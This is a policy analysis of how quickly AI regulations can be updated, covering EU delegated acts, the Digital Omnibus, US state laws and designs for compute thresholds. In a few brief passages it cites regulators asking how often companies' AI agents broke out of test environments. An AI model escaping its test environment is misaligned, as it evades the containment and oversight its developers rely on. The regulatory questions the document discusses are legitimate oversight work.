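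President Trump took office a week after BIS issued the rule. On 13 May, two days before the compliance date, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. The second interval had lasted less than a day, but companies never had to meet the main requirements. Many had objected to the rule and could reasonably hope that a new president would drop it before they had to comply. A longer procedure might have made the rule harder to abandon, though the change of president would have threatened it anyway.

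### Ordinary legislation in the EU

Ordinary EU laws take much longer on average than the procedural minimum for a delegated act. According to the European Parliament's activity report for 2019 to 2024, the average time from the Commission's proposal to signing was 20 months, or 24 months excluding files that Parliament treated as urgent. Laws that Parliament and the Council settled at first reading took 17 months, against 18 in the previous term, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024). Those that went to a second reading took 39 months in both terms.

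The AI Act was slow even by this standard. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, 1,198 days after the Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021.

But the 61 laws that Parliament treated as urgent took only 1.7 months on average. Most dealt with Brexit, Covid-19 or the war in Ukraine. The Commission proposed a law to speed up ammunition production on 3 May 2023, and the institutions signed it on 20 July. Even without the urgent procedure, they signed a law on medicines for Northern Ireland 107 days after the proposal. The uncontested change to the reporting format took just as long.

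In principle, legislators could use the urgent procedure to change the AI Act's threshold faster than the Commission could. An urgent law takes about two months on average, while a delegated act takes about four unless Parliament and the Council both confirm early that they will not object. In practice, legislators would move that fast only in a crisis. Members of the European Parliament complained that the urgent procedure weakened committees' scrutiny, and in 2024 Parliament tightened its rules to make the Commission or the Council justify each request for it in detail.

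#### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The Digital Omnibus amended the AI Act without the urgent procedure's very short timetable, but still took far less time than an average law.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the regulation |
| 26 March 2026 | Parliament adopts its first amendments |
| 13 May 2026 | The Council undertakes to approve the agreed text |
| 16 June 2026 | Parliament votes for it |
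| 29 June 2026 | The Council adopts it |
| 8 July 2026 | The institutions sign it |
| 24 July 2026 | It appears in the Official Journal |
| 27 July 2026 | It enters into force |

The whole process took 250 days. Measured from proposal to signature, as in Parliament's statistics, it took 231 days, or less than eight months.

The main reason was that the duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, although many of the technical standards that companies needed to meet them did not exist. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that legislators separated the regulation from a larger digital package to postpone those duties in time. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* describes the timing as "the very last minute". The package's changes to data protection and cybersecurity law, which the Commission had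 proposed on the same day, were still under negotiation when the AI part took effect.

The Commission also skipped an impact assessment, arguing in its proposal to the European Parliament and Council that the amendments were technical and left no policy options worth comparing. It drew instead on consultations that had begun in April 2025, about seven months before the proposal. Parliament's committees then negotiated a compromise with the Council before the final vote. According to the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament’s first reading* (2026), members adopted only that single compromise amendment.

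The regulation mostly loosened or delayed duties, which helped because the companies it affected had little reason to slow it down. The European Parliament and Council still missed an expected agreement in late April because they could not settle how the Act should apply to products covered by existing safety laws. They also made the law stricter in one respect by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applied from 2 December 2026, 378 days after the Commission's proposal.

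#### Is delegation always quicker?

The Omnibus took 115 fewer days to go from first published text to law than the delegated act on researchers' data access did. So a delegated act is not always quicker than legislation, even when the legislation changes many articles and the delegated act only sets out the details of one.

The Omnibus moved quickly because its deadline worried hundreds of companies and 27 governments. Few technical updates have that much political support. Changing the company-size thresholds took 102 days as a delegated act, but an ordinary law could have taken years just to reach the agenda. Delegation is most useful for changes that matter to specialists but aren't urgent enough to attract a parliamentary majority on their own. Changes to a compute threshold often fit that description.

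### From legal force to the first answers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, 753 days after the AI Act entered into force. It asked providers of systemic-risk models additional questions about their heavier duties. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes the Office's approach before its enforcement powers began that month as very cooperative. The Office may have received notifications and voluntary answers before it sent the formal requests.

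Other regimes allowed much less time. California's SB 53 took effect 94 days after Governor Newsom signed it. New York opened its registration portal 52 days before developers' duties were due to begin.

An update to an existing regime should need less preparation than a new law. If the Commission added a question to the AI Act's documentation list, companies already covered could answer through the channels they already use. A lower threshold would take longer to produce results because newly covered companies would have to hire staff and set up procedures for assessing risk. The Office sent its first requests 22 days after gaining its enforcement powers, so asking a company directly can be much faster than changing the general rule.

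### The routes side by side

The table gives the shortest time the law allows, which excludes drafting, and the closest observed case.

| Route | Legal minimum | Observed time | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | About four months for the AI threshold, less with early clearance | Unused for the threshold; 102 days for company sizes and 365 for platform data, from draft to force | Parliament or the Council; courts afterwards |
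| EU implementing act | No fixed wait | About eight months from reports of drafting to force, for the rules on testing models | A qualified majority of member states in committee; courts afterwards |
| Commission guidelines | None | Three months from consultation to publication | Nobody outside the Commission; courts can reject the interpretation |
| EU designation of one model | Time for the provider to be heard | No known use | Courts afterwards |
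| Ordinary EU law | Eight weeks for national parliaments, which urgency can shorten | 20 months on average from proposal to signature; 250 days to force for the Omnibus | Parliament or the Council |
| California's yearly review, then a bill | About two months from a bill's introduction under the urgency procedure; otherwise usually the next January | No update yet; SB 53's disclosure duties took 176 days from announcement to force | The Legislature, or the governor unless two-thirds of both houses override |
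| New York agency rule | About eleven weeks, or the day of filing in an emergency | No rule yet | Courts afterwards |
| New York law | Three legislative days, or one day in an emergency | 14 weeks from political deal to signature, for the RAISE amendments | Either house, or the governor unless two-thirds of both houses override |
| South Korean decree | About eleven and a half weeks, less in an emergency | 136 days from first draft to force, for the original decree | The president; courts afterwards |
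| US survey under the Defense Production Act | No comment period | About three months from the president's order | The president; courts |
| US regulation under the same Act | 30 days of comments, or none at first in an emergency | Unfinished 131 days after the draft, when Trump revoked the order | The president; courts |
| US interim final rule on exports | None | In force on the day of issue; BIS announced its withdrawal 120 days later | The president; Congress by passing a law |

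The legal minimum is a poor guide to how long a change will take. The routes with the shortest minimums are available only in an emergency, can be undone quickly by the next president, or produce rules that are not binding. Of the two EU delegated acts in the table, one took more than three times as long as the other to go from draft to entry into force.

### Measured against the pace of AI

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. A delay of *m* months therefore corresponds to growth by a factor of 2^(m/3.6). The Omnibus took 250 days, or about 8.2 months:

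2^(8.2/3.6) ≈ 4.9

If the leading model could handle 27-hour tasks when the Commission proposed a rule, and the trend continued, its successors could handle tasks of about 130 hours by the time the rule took effect.

The largest training runs grow more slowly, by a factor of about 4.6 a year on the trend Epoch AI extrapolates. The table applies both trends to delays of the lengths observed above.

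| Time from proposal | Growth in time horizon | Growth in largest training run |
|---|---|---|
| 102 days (company-size thresholds) | 1.9-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 250 days (Digital Omnibus) | 4.9-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 365 days (platform data) | 10-fold | 4.6-fold |
| 20 months (average EU law) | 47-fold | 13-fold |

The last row depends on both trends continuing for almost two years, so its figures are only illustrative. A 47-fold increase in time horizon doesn't mean that a model is 47 times as dangerous or that a rule is 47 times as outdated.

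The two trends matter for different parts of a disclosure rule. A compute threshold goes out of date as training runs grow. Training runs would catch up with a tenfold increase in the threshold in about 18 months, so even a year-long procedure could keep up if officials started the next revision soon after finishing the last. The questions developers must answer go out of date as models learn to do new things. In 2024 few officials would have thought to ask how often a company's agents had broken out of a test environment, but two years later this was among the first things the Commission wanted to know.

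#### How many models a delay brings in

In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 operations and two with more than 10^26, according to the Epoch AI data that Kumar and Manning used. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 was 165 models above the lower threshold (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above the higher one (90% interval 45 to 148).

In June 2025, Epoch AI counted over 30 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Leading developers seldom publish their training compute, so it is hard to establish a comparable total for late 2026 or to check the forecast against what has happened since.

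At the forecast's average pace, the number of models above 10^25 would grow by about three a month:

(165 − 30) ÷ 44 months ≈ 3.1

About 12 more models would cross the threshold before a four-month delegated act took effect, and about 60 before an average EU law did. In the forecast, models cross the threshold more slowly at first and faster later. Not all of their providers would have duties under the AI Act, since some sell only in China, for example, and some models may not count as general-purpose. But the forecast leaves out companies that become providers by modifying someone else's model.

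The forecast also suggests that a single update would achieve little. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, 81 models would still exceed it by the end of 2028 in the median forecast. That is more than twice as many as were above 10^25 in mid-2025, when France and Germany were already pressing for a higher threshold.

### Why the delays are so long

Procedure accounts for only a few months of the delay in most of these cases. The Commission could have changed the AI threshold several times since August 2024, even if Parliament and the Council had used their full objection period each time. Officials may also lack staff or evidence, or may not want to make the change.

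#### Staff

The AI Office has had few staff for its work. About six months before the duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wrote that only around 30 of its 85 staff were working specifically on implementing the AI Act. He wanted more than 200. Pisonero Hernández later reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that the total had passed 140, with over 40 in the AI safety unit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a slightly lower figure for that unit in July.

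Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* attributes the office's hiring problems to salaries far below those at AI companies, a process that takes several months, and rules that exclude people without EU citizenship. Some candidates took other jobs while they waited. The UK's AI Security Institute can pay more than most of the civil service and hire from almost any country. It employed about 250 people by August 2025, though it has no AI law to enforce.

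The AI Office's safety and compliance units together had 71 people, and the Commission expected to add about 40 posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. But the Omnibus also gave the Office new systems to supervise. The Commission estimated that this work would need 53 full-time staff, and that it could move only 15 from elsewhere. A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

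A staff shortage is a weak explanation for leaving a single threshold unchanged for more than two years. A handful of officials could draft the amendment, and the Office published its guidelines in 2025 with fewer people than it has now. The shortage matters more for how the Office sets priorities, because the officials who understand training compute also have to assess companies' safety reports. Leaving the threshold unchanged adds to their workload, since more models cross it every month.

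#### Evidence

The Commission could look up the inflation rate when it raised the company-size thresholds, but no public index gives the compute needed to match the best AI models. The companies that know their own figures have commercial reasons to keep them secret.

Until August 2026, the AI Office could not fine a provider that refused to answer its questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Parliament that requests for information would become mandatory that month, according to Pisonero Hernández. The lack of evidence was therefore a fairly good reason to wait until then, but it is a weaker one now that the Office can ask every large provider how much compute its models used and compare the answers with test results.

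Better evidence wouldn't settle how closely a model must match the best models to belong in the tier, and companies near the threshold would argue over the answer.

#### Political will

The Commission has also been undecided about whether to regulate AI more heavily, according to a New York Times investigation from September summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Commissioners feared economic and geopolitical harm if other countries did not follow. According to the investigation, worries about competitiveness also slowed down the AI Act. Voss, who belongs to the same German party as the Commission's president, said the Commission's working methods were unsuited to such fast changes.

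Political will explains more of the difference between the cases than procedure or staff do. The Omnibus had to pass through more institutions than any delegated act does, but everyone involved knew what would happen on 2 August if they failed. The South Korean government similarly finished its decree the day before the AI Basic Act took effect. The Commission has no such deadline for updating the AI threshold, and nobody in particular is responsible for the models that exceed it.

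A deadline works only if the people who have to meet it face consequences for missing it. The European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver the standards for high-risk AI by April 2025, then extended the deadline to August. According to the European Parliament, they missed both dates. They published one standard in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. By then, legislators had postponed the duties that depended on those standards.

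## Drafting an updating power that gets used

Drafters can make it harder for officials to leave a rule alone, though a statute can't create political will. They can set a date for a decision, list the evidence it must be based on, or have the threshold change automatically if nobody decides. Each device has a drawback, and several make it as easy to weaken a rule as to tighten it.

### How often to review, and on what evidence

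The most detailed scheme for the EU threshold comes from *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues, outside experts who wrote it for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. The study doesn't state the Commission's position, and it is separate from the Centre for the Governance of AI paper whose title begins with the same words. Erben, Negele and colleagues would raise the threshold to 10^26 to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The enforcement authority would then review the threshold twice a year, considering how many models it covers, how much more capable recent models are, and whether developers now need less compute for the same results.

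A threshold has to hold until the next one replaces it, so officials must aim ahead of the frontier. The study reckons that the largest runs double in six months, and that a six-month review period should allow for that. But this assumes that a new figure applies at once, and under Article 97 it can't. If each change takes four months to become law, a figure chosen in January applies from May, and the July review replaces it only in November. Evidence from January then has to last ten months:

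4.6^(10/12) ≈ 3.6

The Commission would have to allow for about 3.6-fold growth instead of twofold. If Parliament or the Council extended its objection period, one change would still be pending when the next review began. Two reviews a year would suit a regulator that can issue rules itself, but one is more realistic for the Commission.

Gathering the evidence for an update is harder than scheduling one. To measure how far better methods reduce the need for compute, researchers have to train large models with and without each method, which is prohibitively expensive at the frontier. Even counting models is difficult. The study's forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25, for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, range from 25 to 2,007.

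Erben and colleagues also give mixed advice on fixed dates. They recommend the twice-yearly reviews in their summary, but in a later chapter they lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, which would build up technical expertise and could notice trends that periodic reviews miss. They warn that companies could use strategic disclosures to influence the threshold under either system. The EU's experience favours fixed dates, because the Commission has never changed the figure even though it already has a permanent office and a "when necessary" clause, which together come close to continuous assessment.

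### A date and a duty to decide

Deadlines can slip, as the one for the Code of Practice did. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Commission published its first review of the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses on 22 May 2026, although the Act calls for one every year from August 2024. The Code and the review were both published late, but the update to the compute threshold, which has no deadline, has not been published at all.

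A duty to review produces only a report. A stronger clause would make the regulator decide each year whether to raise, lower or keep the threshold, and publish its reasons. The US Clean Air Act works roughly this way. The Environmental Protection Agency must review its main air-quality standards every five years, and citizens can sue if it misses the date. The agency set standards for airborne particles in 1987 and missed the next deadline. The American Lung Association sued to enforce it, and in 1994 a federal judge ordered the agency to finish its review. The agency issued stricter standards in July 1997, ten years after the previous ones.

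Officials can satisfy a duty to give reasons with a page of boilerplate. Drafters can make that harder by listing what the reasons must address, such as how many companies the threshold covers, how many the regulator has staff to examine, and which models below the threshold match the best ones. A refusal to update that left out those points would be easier to challenge than a failure to respond at all.

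California's review has a set date each year, but the decision is left to the Legislature, which can ignore the review. Congress solved a similar problem with military bases, whose closure members rarely want in their own districts. Under a 1990 law, an independent commission drew up a list of closures, and once the president approved it, the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution against the whole list. California could likewise let the Department of Technology's definitions take effect unless legislators rejected them within, say, 60 days. The drawback is that an agency's mistake would also become law if legislators were too busy to reject it.

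### A threshold that moves by itself

An index removes the need for a decision. The simplest one multiplies the threshold by a fixed growth factor *g* every year, so that after *t* years it stands at

T = 10^25 × g^t

With *g* set at 4.6, the threshold reaches 2.1 × 10^26 after two years. The largest runs today at the five invented companies are 2 × 10^26 operations (A), 4 × 10^25 (B), 8 × 10^24 (C), 3 × 10^24 (D) and 5 × 10^23 (E). Today's threshold covers A and B. If all five companies' runs grow 4.6-fold a year, the indexed threshold will still cover only A and B after two years, whereas a fixed one would cover all five.

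But somebody has to choose *g*, and reasonable estimates differ. Kumar and Manning found that the total compute used to train notable models grew 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023, while a forecast they give more weight puts growth in computing for AI at 3.4-fold. Those figures describe total computing and not the largest run, but they show how far off a guess might be. Suppose the law assumes 4.6 and the truth is one of the others:

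| Actual yearly growth | Covered after two years | Covered after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4-fold | A, B | A |
| 4.6-fold | A, B | A, B |
| 6.3-fold | A, B, C | A, B, C, D |

The error compounds each year. If runs grow only 3.4-fold a year, the threshold is too high by a factor of 4.6 ÷ 3.4 ≈ 1.35 after one year, 1.8 after two and 4.5 after five. By then the rule no longer covers company B, although B is as far behind A as it was at the start.

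Officials can correct the drift by resetting the index every year or two to match the runs that developers have reported. Or they can avoid the guess by tying the threshold directly to the largest known run. Kumar and Manning describe a version that a regulator resets every three months. The workload then depends on how far below the largest run the threshold is set. Their median forecast is 6 to 8 new models a year with training runs at least about a third the size of the largest, and 20 to 24 with runs at least about a thirtieth its size. Erben and colleagues warn that companies can't plan around a threshold that depends on a rival's next run, and that a leading laboratory could influence it by choosing what to disclose.

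Both kinds of index follow the size of training runs and ignore methods that need less compute, so they can leave out a small model that performs as well as the best ones. An index is therefore safer as a fallback that applies only when the regulator misses its deadline. But if the fallback raises the threshold, companies near the threshold have a reason to lobby for the regulator to miss its deadline.

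In the EU, Article 51(3) would probably allow a delegated act that sets a schedule of figures and dates, since each figure is an amended threshold. An open-ended formula is riskier, because Parliament and the Council would have only one chance to object, without knowing what numbers it would produce.

### Measuring something else

Bommasani and colleagues advise legislators to choose a threshold measure that fits the rule's purpose. Headcount or revenue may suit a rule meant to spare start-ups. Test results are a better fit for preventing misuse, and the number of users is a better fit for watching models that society depends on. They warn against generic measures of company size, because a small developer like DeepSeek can build an influential model while a huge firm in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. Many of the more than 60 responses to their draft stressed that thresholds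 have to adapt.

SB 53 places its heavier duties on frontier developers that pass both a compute threshold and a $500 million revenue threshold. Revenue is easy to audit, but the revenue threshold misses a start-up with $5 billion from investors and nothing yet to sell, however powerful its model. Updating the $500 million figure wouldn't fix this.

Development spending is a measure more closely tied to the model itself. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which would trigger the duties. With a single threshold, a developer could stay below it by changing its mix of human-written data, which is expensive but uses no compute, and machine-generated data, which is cheap but uses a lot. The paper also recommends itemised accounts and updates every three or six months.

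A spending threshold partly adjusts itself as computing gets cheaper. If a chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million. When the price per operation halves, the same money buys 2 × 10^26 operations. This keeps ordinary companies exempt, but it also lets a dangerous model fall below the threshold.

Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, suggest the number of users as a criterion, which they consider harder to game than compute. (Amazon and Microsoft were among the project's supporters, though CERRE, the think tank that published the paper, says they bear no responsibility for its contents.) But a model has no users before release, and the developer of a freely downloadable model may never know how many it has. Meyers and colleagues also expect the compute threshold to matter less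 as the AI Office learns to judge models individually, because the number of providers should stay manageable. That is plausible, but the number of models is less likely to stay manageable if Kumar and Manning's figures are even roughly right.

### Emergency rules and rules drafted in advance

An emergency rule takes effect before legislators scrutinise it. Drafters can make the rule expire unless the legislature confirms it. Britain's public health law lets ministers impose urgent restrictions that lapse after 28 sitting days unless both houses of Parliament approve them. This procedure was fast during the Covid-19 pandemic, but Parliament sometimes debated rules that ministers had already replaced.

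For AI, such a power would suit a simple demand for information, like asking every developer above 10^24 operations whether its agents had ever left a test environment. It would work badly for heavier duties, because a company can't build a risk-assessment team for a rule that may be gone in a month, and many would wait to see whether the rule lasted. A regulator can also renew a temporary rule repeatedly, as New York's procedure allows, so the law should limit renewals.

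Drafting rules in advance saves time at a different point. The Commission needed almost two years to produce its draft on researchers' data access, and most of that kind of work can be done before anything is urgent. European drug regulators assessed "mock-up" vaccines for pandemic influenza in advance, and when a new strain spread in 2009, they authorised versions of them within about four months of the declaration of a pandemic.

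A delegated act could contain a second threshold that takes effect on a stated trigger. For instance, the threshold might fall from 10^25 to 5 × 10^24 if the AI Office found that three models below 10^25 matched the leading models on a named set of tests. Parliament and the Council could object to both figures at the start. The trigger is the weak point, because tests go out of date faster than thresholds do, developers can hold back results, and an official who doesn't want the consequence can delay the finding.

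### What a compute number misses

Suppose the Commission updated the threshold perfectly every year. It would still miss models whose abilities don't come from their own training compute.

A developer can take an existing model that took 8 × 10^24 operations to train and improve it greatly with another 10^24 of fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The total is still below the 10^25 threshold. Erben and colleagues warn that compute thresholds would become useless as an early warning if this practice spread, though they saw no sign of that in 2025. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch such models would also bring in many ordinary ones.

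Reuse can also hide compute. Casper and colleagues point out that the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3 leaves out the cost of training R1, another DeepSeek model whose outputs helped train V3. They would count the training of such a teacher model too, unless it was already openly available. Meyers and colleagues note that the Commission's guidelines treat a model as part of the original when a provider distils it from its own larger model, but not when somebody else does the distilling. In both cases, the smaller model may well inherit the larger one's risks.

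The largest gap is the computing a model does when it is used. *Beyond Training* suggests that an ability which normally takes 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 if the model works longer on each answer or tries many times. A regulator relying on the threshold number alone would have to lower it a hundredfold to cover such a model.

Some existing powers could reach these models, or at least produce information about them:

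| What the number misses | Powers that could help | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap improvements to an existing model | EU designation of a single model; a delegated act on benchmarks | Officials need test results for models they know little about |
| Small models trained on a large one's outputs | EU designation; a New York rule asking large developers about models derived from theirs | New York cannot extend its law to the small model's developer |
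| Heavy computing at the time of use | A new item in Annex XI; a New York reporting rule; a survey under the Defense Production Act | The answers inform officials but don't bring a model into a stricter tier |

The EU's designation power is the broadest because its criteria include autonomy, access to tools and benchmark results. South Korea's decree sets only a figure for training compute. California's Department of Technology can recommend definitions based on what models can do, but legislators would have to adopt them.

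### The same power can loosen the rules

An official who can lower a threshold can usually raise it too, and organised pressure tends to favour raising it. The companies that would escape a duty know who they are and can say what it costs them, while most of the people it protects don't know it exists. France and Germany pressed for a higher EU threshold, and industry lobbying weakened SB 53. Changes by delegated act or decree also attract much less attention than bills do. A critic of AI companies might therefore reasonably prefer a threshold that officials cannot change.

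However, a fixed compute threshold covers more models as training compute grows, so raising it may only restore the coverage that legislators intended. Leaving out the updating power also doesn't protect the rule, because legislators can loosen it themselves, as they did in the Digital Omnibus when they postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

Drafters can also limit the direction of change. Article 6 of the AI Act exempts some systems used in high-risk fields from the high-risk rules, for example if they perform only a narrow procedural task. The Commission may add or change such exemptions if it has concrete and reliable evidence that the systems pose no significant risk. It must delete one if the evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain protection. Under Article 6(8), no change may reduce the Act's overall level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. The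 European Parliament and Council kept that limit in 2026 and added a similar one to Article 2(13), but Article 51(3), on the compute threshold, has none.

Courts can enforce such a limit. In 2001 the US Department of Energy issued a stricter efficiency standard for home air conditioners, then, under a new president, tried to replace it with a weaker one. A federal appeals court blocked the change in January 2004 because the statute forbids the department from weakening a standard it has issued.

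That ban works because a lower limit on energy use is always stricter and air conditioners change slowly. It would be a mistake to let the compute threshold only go down, because a threshold stuck at 10^25 would cover more models every year, and the regulator might not be able to examine them well enough to protect anyone. Copying the wording of Article 6(8) into Article 51(3) would be better but vague, since the Commission could argue that raising the threshold merely keeps pace with frontier models.

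Protecting coverage would be more useful than protecting the threshold number. The law could cap the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run, or require it always to cover at least the 15 largest models. It could also demand more evidence for loosening the threshold than for tightening it. Erben and colleagues would treat evaluations that consistently found little risk in the covered models as a signal to raise the threshold, and a statute could require such findings before any increase. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 did the opposite, making it easier to release companies from the rules than to add them.

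One-way limits will make officials hesitate to tighten rules they can't easily loosen later, especially when the evidence is thin.

### Speed and legal certainty

Companies need to know which rules will apply before they commit money to a training run. According to *Training Compute Thresholds*, developers plan their infrastructure 3 to 12 months before training begins, and training takes another 2 to 6 months. A threshold that changed every quarter could change several times within one project.

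Most of this uncertainty is avoidable. The law could apply the threshold in force on the day training starts, so that a later change would not affect a run already under way. Developers might then rush to start before a lower threshold took effect, but a time limit would curb this, for example by protecting only models released within a year. The regulator could also publish the range in which it expects future thresholds to fall, as Erben and colleagues recommend. If the threshold were 10^26 and officials expected it to grow four- to five-fold a year, the range two years ahead would be 1.6 to 2.5 × 10^27. A company planning a run above that range, at 5 × 10^27, could start hiring its safety staff, while one planning a run below it, at 5 × 10^26, could probably wait.

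During a six-month notice period, the largest training runs would about double in size, which a sensible threshold can allow for. Companies far above the threshold lose nothing with or without notice, so the argument about certainty applies mainly to companies near it.

The case for notice is much weaker when officials only want to ask a new question. A developer that already reports to the AI Office can say within weeks how often its agents have broken out of a test environment. After a six-month wait, the answer may describe models the developer has already replaced.
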